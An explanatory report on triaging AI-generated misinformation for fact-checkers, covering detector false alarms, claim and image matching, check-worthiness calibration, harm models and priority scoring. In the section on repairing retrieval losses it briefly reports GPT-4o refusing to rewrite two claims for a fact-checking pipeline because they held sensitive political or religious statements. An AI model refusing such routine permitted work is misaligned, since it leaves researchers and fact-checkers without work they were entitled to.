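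In *Rumeur ou drame avéré*, Leduc (2026) treated both the lack of official confirmation and the appearance of generated pictures as reasons to doubt the attack. The lack of confirmation is a good reason, but the pictures are a weak one, since people also generated pictures of Maduro's detention and the bottles for Gaza. Once fact-checkers discount the picture, the story is about as credible as it was before anyone posted it. Summers avoided this problem in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, written for the Australian news agency AAP, by judging only the narrower claim that the images showed scenes of the riots, which a watermark can settle.

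Often, however, fact-checkers have no watermark to rely on. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues counted the kinds of evidence of AI use in their 112 articles, many of which used several:

| Evidence | Articles |
|---|---|
| Visible or audible flaws, such as a third hand | 68 |
| Conflicts with verified facts, such as the wrong clothes | 63 |
| No credible reports to support the claim | 60 |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
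| Watermarks | 36 |
| Statements from the subject or another interested party | 32 |
| Expert analysis | 19 |

Conflicts with verified facts, denials from the people concerned and a lack of reports are evidence about the claim itself. With such evidence, fact-checkers may establish that the claim is false before they know how the picture was made, and finding out then adds little to the verdict. The picture's origin is also often uncertain. Only 33 of the 112 articles stated outright that AI was involved, and another 13 called it almost certain.

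### When people dismiss real pictures as fake

Wrongly labeling an image as AI-generated can also discredit a true claim. In October 2023, a Community Note on X described a real, graphic image from the war between Israel and Hamas as AI-generated. The note later disappeared, according to Poynter, but people who had already read it may never have learned that it was wrong.

Errors like this could become common if platforms published detector results automatically. In the queue of 10,000 posts, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of real images would flag about 430 posts with real pictures and no false claims. Some of those pictures might be the best available evidence of a crime or a disaster. A false alarm inside a triage system wastes a few minutes of a fact-checker's time, but a wrong public label could lead thousands of people to reject good evidence. A detector's score alone therefore does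 not justify a public label.

### Choosing the check and setting the rank

Knowing an image's provenance is more useful for deciding which check to do first than which posts deserve attention. The most important question is whether the post offers the image as proof or only as an illustration.

| Situation | First check | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|
| Picture offered as proof, with a watermark from an AI company | Confirm what the mark covers, then look for independent evidence of the event | Can move up, since a finding about the picture may be quick to publish |
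| Picture offered as proof, with only a detector's flag | Look for a watermark, the original, other photographs and news reports | None until other evidence supports the flag |
| Generated illustration of a checkable claim | Check the words in the usual way | None |
| Detector's verdict is "real", or there is no watermark | Establish when and where the picture was taken | Should not move down |

An AI watermark needs confirmation because someone may have used AI only to sharpen a real photograph. After publishing a finding about the picture, the team should keep the claim about the event open as a separate item. Otherwise a system might mark the story of the French couple as settled when the team has only resolved the question about the picture.

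A flag could also affect rank if a team's own records show that flagged posts in a particular stream are much more likely to make false claims. The team would have to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged posts, because published fact-checks cover mostly false claims. With the perfect detector in the queue of 10,000, samples of 200 posts each would contain about 16 false claims among the flagged posts and nine among the unflagged ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If only 1% of posts without false claims had generated images, as might be the case on a page for local news, samples of the same size would contain about 91 and nine false claims.

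## Do claim detection and claim matching still work on machine-made claims?

Claim matching works fairly well when a language model only rewords a claim that fact-checkers have already checked. It works less well when the model also changes the names, and it can't help with a claim that nobody has checked. Matching pictures is harder, because an image generator can make a new one for every post. Apparently no one has published a test of whether check-worthiness scoring works on machine-written claims.

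### How text matching works

A typical matcher compares a new claim with an archive of checked claims in four steps:

1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the new claim into a vector q. It has already turned every checked claim into a vector v.
2. **Retrieve.** The system ranks the checked claims by cosine similarity, cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| |v|), and keeps the nearest ones, often 50.
3. **Rerank.** A slower model reads the new claim next to each candidate and puts the list in a better order.
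4. **Apply a threshold.** If the best score is high enough, the system reports a match. Otherwise the claim joins the queue as a new one.

Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between pairs of claims. With a general multilingual embedding model, pairs that the same fact-check could settle were 0.22 apart on average, while pairs that looked similar but needed different checks were 0.42 apart. Fine-tuning the model on 28,000 matching pairs changed these averages to 0.20 and 0.52. The wider gap makes it easier to choose a threshold for matching claims, but some pairs will still fall on the wrong side of it.

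People also need a rule for deciding when two sentences make the same claim. Under the guidelines for human annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), two versions are different claims if any possible evidence could support one but not the other. Changing "20% better" to "25% better" makes a new claim, while changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" doesn't. By this rule, "There are seven million patients on NHS waiting lists" and "There are seven million cases on NHS waiting lists" are different claims. The first is the common error and the second is correct, but an embedding model would probably place them very close together.

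### Two hundred versions of one claim

Suppose someone asks a language model for 200 versions of the sentence about seven million patients, in several styles and languages, and posts each from a different account. A matcher with 90% recall links 180 of them to the existing fact-check and leaves 20 in the queue. With 60% recall, it leaves 80. Staff would recognise many of these as repeats, but only after reading them, and each one could displace a new claim from the shortlist.

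Lowering the threshold recovers some of the missed versions. The table's figures are invented and describe a queue that also contains 5,000 other sentences about hospitals and waiting times.

| Similarity threshold | Versions matched | Versions left in the queue | Other sentences wrongly matched | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 120 | 80 | 5 | 96% |
| 0.70 | 160 | 40 | 50 | 76% |
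| 0.60 | 180 | 20 | 200 | 47% |

A platform that labelled posts automatically at the lowest threshold would attach the correction to 200 posts that never made the claim, perhaps including some that correctly said "cases".

Systems that group new posts with each other can make larger mistakes. *MultiClaimNet* (2025) describes how a missing link can split one claim into several groups, and how a post containing two claims can merge unrelated groups. For example, a post about both the waiting list and a hospital closure could put every post about either topic in one group. In an example from Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, a general embedding model split one claim into three groups. The versions were in different languages, and some said "heart attack" where others said "heart poison".

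A matcher's published recall may not apply to a campaign that spreads 200 versions of one claim. Benchmarks average recall over many different claims, but the matcher can miss many of these versions at once, for instance if half of them are in a language that its embedding model handles badly.

### Retrieval after rewording

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested 12 retrieval models on claims edited the way social media users edit them. GPT-4o wrote five candidate versions of each claim for each kind of edit, then discarded those that the original fact-check no longer seemed to cover. The main measure was mean average precision over the first 20 results. A claim with one relevant fact-check scores 1 if that fact-check comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 0 if it isn't in the first 20.

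The table shows how many percentage points the average score changed on a collection of tweets and nearly 60,000 fact-check articles. The small model is all-mpnet-base-v2, which is popular and takes little compute to run. The large one is SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is based on a language model with seven billion parameters.

| Edit to the claim | Small model, retrieval only | Small model, with reranking | Large model, retrieval only |
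|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rewording by GPT-4o | −9.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Many typos and slang | −11.2 | −6.6 | −4.2 |
| Rewriting in Nigerian Pidgin | −8.6 | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| Replacing all names | −3.7 | −10.5 | −9.4 |

Rewording by a language model was one of the milder edits. It changed retrieval scores by between −9.2 and +5.3 points across all the models and both collections. Magomere and colleagues suggest that scores sometimes rose because rewording can add useful search terms. Much cruder edits did more damage. Putting claims in capital letters lowered one model's score by 35.4 points, though developers can avoid this by ignoring case.

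The test probably understates what deliberate evasion could achieve. GPT-4o saw the relevant fact-check while it reworded each claim, so it may have borrowed the check's vocabulary. A human review of a sample also found that the filter had kept only about 56% of the valid versions, and the rejected ones may have been harder to match. Someone trying to avoid a match could instead test many versions against a public embedding model and post only those whose embeddings are far from the original's. The test used only English claims.

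Changing names is a more serious problem because a language model can rewrite one story for a hundred towns. Sometimes the old fact-check still applies, as when "a Harvard study" becomes "an Oxford study". But if the crowded corridor in Derby becomes one in Leicester, fact-checkers have a new claim to investigate. Full Fact gave names more weight in its matcher so that it wouldn't match claims about France with claims about Spain. The same change could make it miss a repeated hoax when only the place name is different.

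### What repaired the losses

Magomere and colleagues tried three ways to improve the small model. They fine-tuned it on claims paired with matching fact-checks, trained it to give edited claims the same vectors as the originals, and had GPT-4o rewrite each incoming claim in a standard form before the search. Together, the three methods raised the average score from 0.66 to 0.89 for claims with replaced names on the collection used for training.

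The gains were smaller on 721 claims from a different period and platform. Fine-tuning and standard rewriting raised the score from 0.53 to 0.62, while a large embedding model scored 0.64 without either. The researchers didn't test these methods on claims reworded by a language model, although rewriting every claim in a standard form should work well on them. But rewriting requires paying for a language model to process every incoming claim, and GPT-4o refused to rewrite two claims because they contained sensitive political or religious statements.

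Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, tested larger changes of form. GPT-4o-mini expanded 5,000 false headlines into 500-word articles, translated shorter expansions into five languages, and turned the headlines into multiple-choice questions. An embedding model then found the nearest headline in a database of known falsehoods, and Llama 3.1 decided whether the two matched. They report that the system was accurate for all three formats and across languages. But every false text came from a headline in the database, so they did not test the system on new falsehoods. They also asked Llama whether a text discussed the same topic as a false headline, so an article debunking the headline might match it too.

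These results support the argument that rewording harms matching based on meaning less than it harms detection based on style. BERT lost far more accuracy to rewriting in the shortcut tests by Wan and colleagues than any retrieval model lost to GPT-4o's rewording, although those tests exaggerate the loss by design. The difference makes sense because rewording changes a claim's style but keeps its meaning.

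### Language models as a second reader

Language models can also help match claims by judging the fact-checks that an embedding model retrieves. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, built such a system around 206,000 fact-checks in 39 languages. They first compared retrieval methods on social media posts in 20 languages. The best embedding model put a correct fact-check among its first ten results for 84% of posts, compared with 62% for BM25, an older method that scores shared words.

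The team then took 1,000 posts in ten languages, retrieved the 50 nearest fact-checks for each, and asked language models to keep only the relevant ones.

| Filter | Irrelevant checks removed | Relevant checks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold alone | 86.3% | 25.6% |
| Mistral Large | 90.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2% | 43.9% |

If two of the 50 candidates were relevant, Mistral Large would leave a fact-checker with about six to read. It would discard a relevant check about once in six or seven cases, and a filter can't recover a check that the embedding model failed to retrieve. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The study didn't separate machine-written posts from others. Five journalism students and an academic tried the finished tool and generally found it helpful, but no professional fact-checkers took part.

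Translating a claim that has already been fact-checked is still an easy way to keep it from being matched to the existing check. Rastogi (2025), in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, describes a set of small models that found a correct check in the first ten results for 92% of posts in a contest's multilingual track, but for only 80% in the cross-lingual track, where the post and the check are in different languages. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) points out that most studies cover English or a few other widely used languages, so performance may be worse in the rest.

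### Matching pictures

The simplest way to recognise a repeated picture is a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the file. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large image collection, explains a common version:

1. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Use a mathematical transform to separate broad patterns of light and dark from fine detail, and keep an 8 by 8 block of numbers that describe the broad patterns.
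3. Write 1 for each number above the block's median and 0 for the others, which gives 64 bits.
4. Compare two pictures by counting the bits that differ, called the Hamming distance.

In MONET's examples, pictures at a distance of 2 are identical-looking copies, and those at a distance of 4 are still versions of the same image. At larger distances, the method starts to match unrelated pictures with similar layouts. For example, a beach could match a snowfield if both are under a pale sky. This hash can also miss copies that have been cropped, mirrored or recoloured.

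Hashes have been useful because people forward the same files. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020) used a 256-bit hash from Facebook to compare nearly 20,000 images from Indian fact-checking sites with millions from WhatsApp, and found roughly 200 images that fact-checkers had judged false. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) estimated that matching known images and messages could identify up to 40% of the misinformation shared in public WhatsApp groups.

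Learned image similarity works more like text matching. The system in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses DINOv2, a network trained to give a picture and its cropped, blurred or recoloured copies similar vectors. It converts each vector into bits and reports a match when enough bits agree. This method catches many altered copies that a simple hash misses, but it still looks for versions of an existing picture.

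### When every post has a new picture

Suppose each of the 200 posts about the waiting list has its own generated picture of a crowded corridor. No two pictures come from the same original, so their simple hashes would usually differ by far more than 4 bits. A learned system might still group the pictures because they show similar scenes, but it might also include a genuine photograph of a crowded corridor.

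*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) measured visual reuse in pictures that generators based on well-known images. Even among pairs with the highest similarity rating, the estimated share of reused visual content ranged from 4% to 93%. A high score can therefore mean a near copy or a new picture of the same subject. A triage system can use such scores to suggest groups, but a verdict on one picture shouldn't automatically apply to the rest of its group.

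Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Images Marked July 1985 Shows Trump and Epstein On Yacht* (2026) reports that at least two images of Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein in swim briefs, supposedly taken on a yacht in July 1985, appeared online on 11 September 2026. One had an AI label, and tools from Hive and OpenAI identified both as AI-generated. Software that compared only the image files might have treated them as two cases, but claim matching would link the posts through the names, the date and the yacht.

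Searching for known fakes is still worthwhile because many people share popular ones unchanged. The tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) uses a service to compare the images on a web page with a database of debunked fakes, and warns the user about any match. Finding no match is little evidence that an image is genuine. *EviScene* (2026), which gives an AI agent instructions for investigating images, similarly tells it to treat reverse image search results as unverified candidates, and an empty result only as a sign that this particular search found no trace.

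### Scoring the check-worthiness of machine-written claims

Whether a claim that matches nothing in the archive makes the shortlist depends on its check-worthiness score. Machine writing could change these scores. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020), a paper on a later version of ClaimBuster, cites evidence that replacing words with synonyms can strongly affect a classifier's output. The paper leaves protection against this to future work.

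Adding machine-written examples to the training data could introduce another error. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) warns that if developers generate only the examples that aren't worth checking, a model may learn to recognise synthetic text instead of check-worthiness. It would then give low scores to machine-written claims, however harmful they were. The same shortcut made text detectors treat machine authorship as a sign of falsehood.

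A newer method corrects scores without retraining the model. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, wanted to avoid the cost of running a large model on every claim. Their method finds the k most similar claims that people have already labelled and measures how wrong the small model was about them:

corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the k neighbours

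The label is 1 for a check-worthy claim and 0 for any other. Suppose the model scores a new claim 0.30, below the cutoff of 0.50. Its three neighbours have labels of 1, 1 and 0, and the model scored them 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30. Subtracting each score from its label gives errors of 0.80, 0.60 and −0.30, which average 0.37. Adding that average to the new claim's score raises it to 0.67, so the claim passes.

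The researchers tested the method on statements from the 2016 US presidential debates and on a collection from CheckThat! 2024. On the debates, it raised the weighted F1 of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 0.568 to 0.760. Weighted F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. Most of the gain came from better recognition of statements that weren't worth checking, for which F1 rose from 0.587 to 0.827, while F1 for check-worthy statements rose only from 0.517 to about 0.57. The weighted F1 of Claude Opus 4.6 rose less, from 0.832 to 0.858.

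Similar neighbours can also mislead the method. The statement "I have no loans from Russia" was check-worthy, but the correction lowered its score from 0.30 to −0.33. Amatya and colleagues tested no machine-written claims, so their results don't show how the method would handle them. If most of the labelled neighbours are human-written, the correction measures how the model misjudges human writing and wouldn't remove an error that occurs only with a language model's more polished sentences. A team could add labelled machine-written claims to the set of neighbours without retraining, provided it included both claims that are check-worthy and claims that aren't.

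Even an accurate model could rank claims badly because of how check-worthiness is defined. Amatya and colleagues' instructions give the highest scores to high-stakes claims that affect society and contain numbers or cite studies. A language model can easily add an invented percentage and study to a minor rumour, which might then outrank a serious claim in plain words. Testing for this would require scoring the same claims with and without such additions. A separate test could compare human-written claims with machine rewordings that keep the same facts, so that any consistent difference in score would come from the wording.

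## Which claims should fact-checkers take first?

Fact-checkers should usually start with claims that could do serious harm and that they can settle in time to prevent some of it. It is hard to estimate the harm before checking a claim, and then to decide how many hours of work the claim justifies.

### The usual criteria

| Criterion | Question for the fact-checker | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
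| Reach | How many people have seen the claim? | Most viewers may not believe it |
| Speed of spread | How many more people will see it soon? | A fast-spreading joke may do no damage |
| Checkability | Could available evidence settle it? | Easy claims can displace important ones |
| Public interest | Does the answer matter to public debate or people's decisions? | Editors may confuse what matters with what attracts readers |
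| Potential harm | What could happen if people believed it? | The answer is a forecast |

High reach is a reason to check a claim. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* found that fact-checkers use reach mainly to judge whether the public needs a check, because they worry that publishing one too early will spread the claim further. That risk can be a reason to leave a claim alone when few people have seen it.

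For *Misinformation as a Harm*, Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries. All of them prioritised claims that could lead to physical harm, such as rumours that provoke violence or falsehoods that put people off vaccines. One said that a simple rumour about child kidnapping had caused several deaths in India. Many also worried about harm to society, such as damage to elections. They looked for emotional language, false deadlines, attacks on marginalised groups and subjects on which the public had little reliable information. But they mostly decided case by case, without a fixed procedure.

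Some claims matter mainly because they add to a larger story. One interviewee mentioned a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in a T-shirt with an anti-vaccination emblem, which could pass for a joke but could also reinforce opposition to vaccines. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) describes a clip in which a woman argues that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because they disturb Muslims. Probably few people would act on this clip alone, but dozens like it could increase hostility towards Muslims. Software that scores each post separately would miss that effect.

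Sehat and colleagues turned their findings into a questionnaire called FABLE. It covers social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. Four more fact-checkers commented on a draft, but that doesn't show whether the questionnaire leads to better choices.

### How fact-checkers weigh the criteria

Fact-checkers may search for claims using different criteria from the ones they call important. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, a 2024 preprint published in final form in October 2025, compared the two. Its 16 participants, from six countries, were 14 working journalists and two researchers with fact-checking experience.

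They searched about 500 old tweets about COVID-19 with a prototype that had four sliders, one for each criterion. For every tweet, four classifiers estimated the probability that it was verifiable, likely false, likely harmful and of interest to the public. The classifiers were roughly 70% to 75% accurate. The prototype then ranked the tweets by

score = W₁²P₁² + W₂²P₂² + W₃²P₃² + W₄²P₄²

where each P is a classifier's probability and each W is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the participant set with the slider. Participants could also describe a criterion of their own in plain words, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would add it to the ranking.

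| Criterion | Stated importance, out of 5 | Average slider weight |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harmful | 4.81 | 0.62 |
| Likely false | 4.63 | 0.73 |
| Interest to the public | 4.50 | 0.39 |
| Verifiable | 4.44 | 0.77 |

Verifiability had the lowest stated importance but the highest slider weight. With so few participants, the differences in stated importance could easily be due to chance. The low weight for public interest is the clearest result, though this may be partly because nearly every tweet about a pandemic is of public interest, so that slider does little to separate them.

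Most participants worked through the criteria in levels. They set one or two sliders high and left them there, adjusted others as they searched, and largely ignored the rest. Eight participants used three clear levels, six used two, and two showed no such pattern. Several treated verifiability as the prerequisite, but three from India put harm first. One of them said he would respond to a very harmful claim even if it was an opinion, by publishing other relevant opinions to balance it.

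Priorities also depended on the news and on funding. One participant said that potential harm had mattered most at the height of the pandemic, while public interest mattered more during the war between Israel and Gaza. Others prioritized claims that social media platforms wanted them to check, because the platforms paid for the work.

The ranking formula doesn't fully match this way of working, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a very low score on another. Suppose a participant sets the weights for verifiability and harm to 1 and the others to 0. An angry opinion with probabilities of 0.1 for verifiability and 0.9 for harm scores 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. A claim with 0.6 for both scores only 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, so the opinion ranks higher although nobody can check it. Multiplying the two probabilities instead would rank the claim higher, with 0.36 against 0.09 for the opinion.

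Participants rated the four sliders 4.62 out of 5 for investigating several criteria, compared with 3.38 for a single check-worthiness slider. However, they weren't significantly more satisfied with the claims they found. The study used only text, so it doesn't show how they would have weighed a striking AI-generated picture.

### A model for judging potential harm

A slider labelled "harmful" does not specify what counts as harm or how to predict it. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) defines harm as an objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society. Examples include illness, violence, distorted public policy and losses to a business. Under this definition, a false belief or a moment of anger alone does not count as harm.

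Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, developed the model by studying 250 inaccurate or misleading claims. He compared those that had contributed to harm with similar ones that had not. The model asks three questions in order:

1. **Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantively false understanding?** A report of a plane crash can name the wrong type of aircraft and still leave readers with an accurate picture of what happened. A report that names the wrong winner of an election can't. If a claim is only narrowly inaccurate, the assessment ends here.
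2. **Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question?** In 2016, thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a paedophile network at a Washington pizza restaurant, and it took only one of them to attack the place. A damaging boycott or a changed election result would take thousands of people.
3. **Can those people act on the belief, and do they want to?** They might act at once, or later if they keep hearing the same or similar claims.

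Suppose somebody generates a fake council notice telling residents of Mill Street in Hereford to leave their homes because of a flood. The notice is substantively false, and it can cause harm if only a few dozen residents believe it, since they can leave immediately. If the notice spreads only among people in another country, a million of them could believe it without anyone leaving Mill Street. Fact-checkers who ranked claims by reach alone would therefore check the second case first, even though the first is more likely to cause harm.

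Fact-checkers can read the comments on a claim to judge whether people believe it. If there are none, they can use the model's five clues: how plausible the claim is, how easy it is to understand, whether it repeats a familiar story, how strongly it affects people's emotions, and how credible its source seems. The model also requires evidence that similar claims have caused similar harm before. This requirement discourages speculation, but it could lead fact-checkers to underrate a new kind of harm.

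A claim can do harm even if nobody believes it. A false story can damage the mental health of someone traumatised by earlier events, even if that person knows it is untrue. A sensational headline can spread a computer virus to people who click on it out of curiosity. A false number can enter an official procedure and affect its outcome, whether or not the staff believe it. Software that looked only for signs that people believe a claim would miss all three kinds of harm.

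### Do different users reach the same answer?

CAMRI, a media research institute at the University of Westminster, describes a six-month 2024 trial in *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*. Cunliffe-Jones and staff from Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact turned the predictive model into two questionnaires. The first has seven questions for choosing which claims to check. The second has 14 questions and can be answered only after the check is finished, which is too late for triage. The participants used this second questionnaire to assess 100 false claims.

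Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the trial independently. They found that the shorter questionnaire helped users notice harms they had overlooked and quickly set aside claims with little potential for harm. They also found that applying the model consistently across people and organisations was difficult. Cunliffe-Jones still lists consistency as an open question, along with whether the predictions match what later happens.

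Neither account reports how often two users agreed. Researchers could measure this by having two people assess the same 100 claims separately. Suppose each person calls 40 claims potentially harmful, and they give the same answer for 80. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 52 (16 harmful and 36 harmless). A common measure called Cohen's kappa compares the actual agreement with that baseline:

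kappa = (80 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.58

Their agreement is therefore 58% of the way from chance to perfect, though two people can agree and both be wrong. Testing the predictions would also require following up the claims that users judged harmless, which the Wisconsin researchers recommended recording.

### Potential harm in 112 AI-generated or altered items

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, applied the model to 112 items, including the Maduro and stealth bomber pictures. People in the UK saw them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The table divides the items in two ways.

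| Assessment | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substantively false or misleading | 94 | 83.9% |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Potential for specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| Little or no potential for specific harm | 66 | 58.9% |

Under the model, a claim that is only narrowly inaccurate cannot cause specific harm as misinformation, so all 46 potentially harmful items should be among the 94 misleading ones. That leaves 48 substantively misleading items with little or no potential to cause specific harm. Fact-checkers therefore can't determine how urgent an item is just by establishing that it is AI-generated and false.

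The possible harms included violent unrest, financial scams, bad health advice and abuse serious enough to affect someone's health. The study's breakdown of who could be affected adds up to 58 outcomes, so some items must have had more than one. Of these outcomes, 39 could affect a large part or all of society, for example through changes in political attitudes. Such gradual changes are harder to trace to a particular fake than money lost in a scam.

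The 41.1% figure covers only items that fact-checkers had chosen, so it is not an estimate for all AI-generated falsehoods, let alone all AI-generated content. Suppose 1,000 AI-generated falsehoods are circulating and 50 of them (5%) could cause specific harm. If fact-checkers pick up 60% of those 50 and 5% of the rest, they will have 30 potentially harmful items and about 48 others. Potentially harmful items would then make up 38% of their sample, more than seven times the true rate.

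The study also doesn't show whether AI-generated falsehoods are more harmful than human-made ones, because it includes no human-made items for comparison. The 100 claims from the 2024 trial can't serve as that comparison because they came from Africa and Europe during election campaigns, and the fields in which harm was possible reflected those circumstances. A fair comparison would take random samples of both kinds of falsehood from the same places and months. Ideally, the assessors would not know how each item was made, and people who hadn't helped to develop the model should do at least some of the scoring.

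### Ranking by harm and by hours of work

A simple way to combine the criteria is to estimate

priority score = probability that the claim is false × viewers × harm weight

The harm weight is an estimate of the average harm per viewer if the claim is false. A serious health claim has a weight of 1, and a claim that does a hundredth as much harm per viewer has a weight of 0.01. Dividing the score by the hours a check takes gives a score per hour.

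In this invented example, Item A is an AI-generated picture with a made-up story about a politician rescuing a dog. Item B is a post that uses real hospital figures to argue that a common heart medicine is dangerous.

| | Item A: politician and dog | Item B: heart medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability false | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Viewers | 2 million | 100,000 |
| Harm weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Priority score | 19,800 | 60,000 |
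| Hours to check | 0.5 | 4 |
| Score per hour | 39,600 | 15,000 |

The medicine post has about three times the priority score of the dog picture but takes eight times as long to check, so dividing each score by the hours needed puts the dog picture first. In an eight-hour day, one fact-checker could debunk 16 items like the dog picture, with a combined score of 316,800, or check two like the medicine post, with a combined score of 120,000. If the scores were accurate and every check prevented the same share of the harm, the 16 quick checks would do more good.

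But the order depends heavily on the harm weight, which is a guess. The dog picture's score per hour is 3.96 million times its harm weight, so it falls below the medicine post's score of 15,000 if the weight is less than about 0.0038. Two careful people could easily give the picture weights of 0.01 and 0.003, and so rank the two items in opposite orders.

Counting past viewers can also mislead, since a check mostly helps people who haven't yet seen the claim or acted on it. Suppose the dog picture will reach only 50,000 more people, while the medicine post will reach another 400,000. The scores per hour based on future viewers are then 990 for the picture and 60,000 for the post, so the post comes first. Speed of spread is therefore more useful than total reach if a team can estimate it. Deadlines matter too, because a check of a false report that a candidate has withdrawn is much less useful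 after the polls close.

Multiplying by viewers also assumes that each additional viewer adds the same harm. One person carried out the Pizzagate attack, while changing an election takes thousands. For claims like these, a team would do better to estimate the chance that enough people will act, as the harm model does, than to count viewers.

### When quick debunks crowd out harder claims

If 16 new items like the dog picture arrive every day, a fact-checker who always picks the item with the highest score per hour will never reach the medicine post. That volume is quite plausible, since Full Fact found that invented, heart-warming stories about British politicians, with AI-generated pictures, had flooded Facebook.

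Faster debunking can make the problem worse. If a watermark let the fact-checker debunk the dog picture in ten minutes, the picture's score per hour would rise from 39,600 to 118,800, although it would be no more harmful. Filling the fact-checker's day would then take 48 such pictures, which an image generator could easily supply.

The neglected claims may be the more common ones. According to Gulf Today, Full Fact warned in its annual report for 2026 that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication. To check the medicine post, a fact-checker would need to find the original hospital figures, work out what they measure and probably consult a doctor. Some of that effort can be wasted. Sehat and colleagues interviewed a fact-checker from a small Ukrainian organisation who had asked a large international company for comment and received no reply.

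The score also treats the sixteenth dog picture as though it were as useful to debunk as the first. Many of the same people will have seen the earlier pictures and checks, so each new check may add less. Suppose each one is worth 20% less than the one before:

score per hour of the nth check = 39,600 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

The fifth check scores about 16,200 per hour, which is more than the medicine post's 15,000, but the sixth scores only about 13,000. The fact-checker should therefore debunk five pictures, then spend four hours on the medicine post, and use the remaining hour and a half for three more pictures.

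Giving each further fake of the same kind a lower value would be wrong when their harm accumulates. Another clip like the one about church bells might matter more if viewers have already seen twenty. Even the kind stories about politicians might do harm in large numbers, since one commenter told a politician that people would vote for someone who showed compassion to animals. A team can treat the whole series as one item and estimate its combined harm and the hours needed to investigate it. Full Fact's investigation of the politician stories led Meta to remove some of the most prolific accounts, which sixteen separate articles about dog pictures might not have achieved.

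A team could also make potential harm a prerequisite, as some participants in the slider study did, and use the score per hour only for claims that pass. A minimum harm weight of 0.05 would exclude the dog picture but keep the medicine post, however many similar pictures arrived. The team might still occasionally debunk a harmless viral fake, perhaps to teach readers how to recognise one. But the minimum would work only if staff assigned harm weights consistently. If one person would rate a claim 0.04 and another 0.06, whether it passed would depend on who read it.

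## Can AI systems do the checking themselves?

AI systems can already settle many written claims if good evidence exists online and their search finds it. They are much less reliable on new pictures and on facts that have recently changed. Automated checking lets a team handle more claims, but someone still has to decide which verdicts to trust.

### How an automated checker works

Suppose a system receives the post "There are seven million patients on NHS waiting lists, twice as many as in 2019." It would typically take four steps:

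1. **Split.** A language model divides the post into claims that make sense on their own, here the number of patients and the comparison with 2019.
2. **Search.** The system turns each claim into search queries and collects pages, ideally including the official figures.
3. **Compare.** A model reads each claim beside the evidence and judges whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient.
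4. **Answer.** The system gives a verdict with its sources, or declines to give one.

A small error rate per claim becomes a larger error rate per post when posts contain several claims. If a system judges each claim correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges every claim correctly in 81% of posts with two claims but only 59% of posts with five.

The accuracy of an automated fact-checker often depends more on its search for evidence than on its model. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, from simple baselines to leading fact-checking systems, on four collections of claims. Replacing retrieved evidence with evidence selected by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On social media claims about the climate, language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than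 with none. Some newer systems let the model trigger another search when its confidence is low, which should reduce this problem.

A good score on one subject is also weak evidence of a good score on another. The system that did best on expert-written scientific claims scored a macro-F1 of 0.70 on them but only 0.31 on social media claims about the climate.

### Tests on recent information

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff at the charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A few also gave inconsistent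 answers to the same question. Repeating questions daily is a good way to expose inconsistency, but 22 questions are too few to establish a general accuracy rate.

AI models can give outdated answers even with web search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), also from October, examines 225 facts that changed after the models' training, in areas such as drug labels, finance and sport. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 24 of 103 open questions correctly. With search, models could still fail to use evidence available to them, possibly because they read the short extracts on the results page and never open the linked pages.

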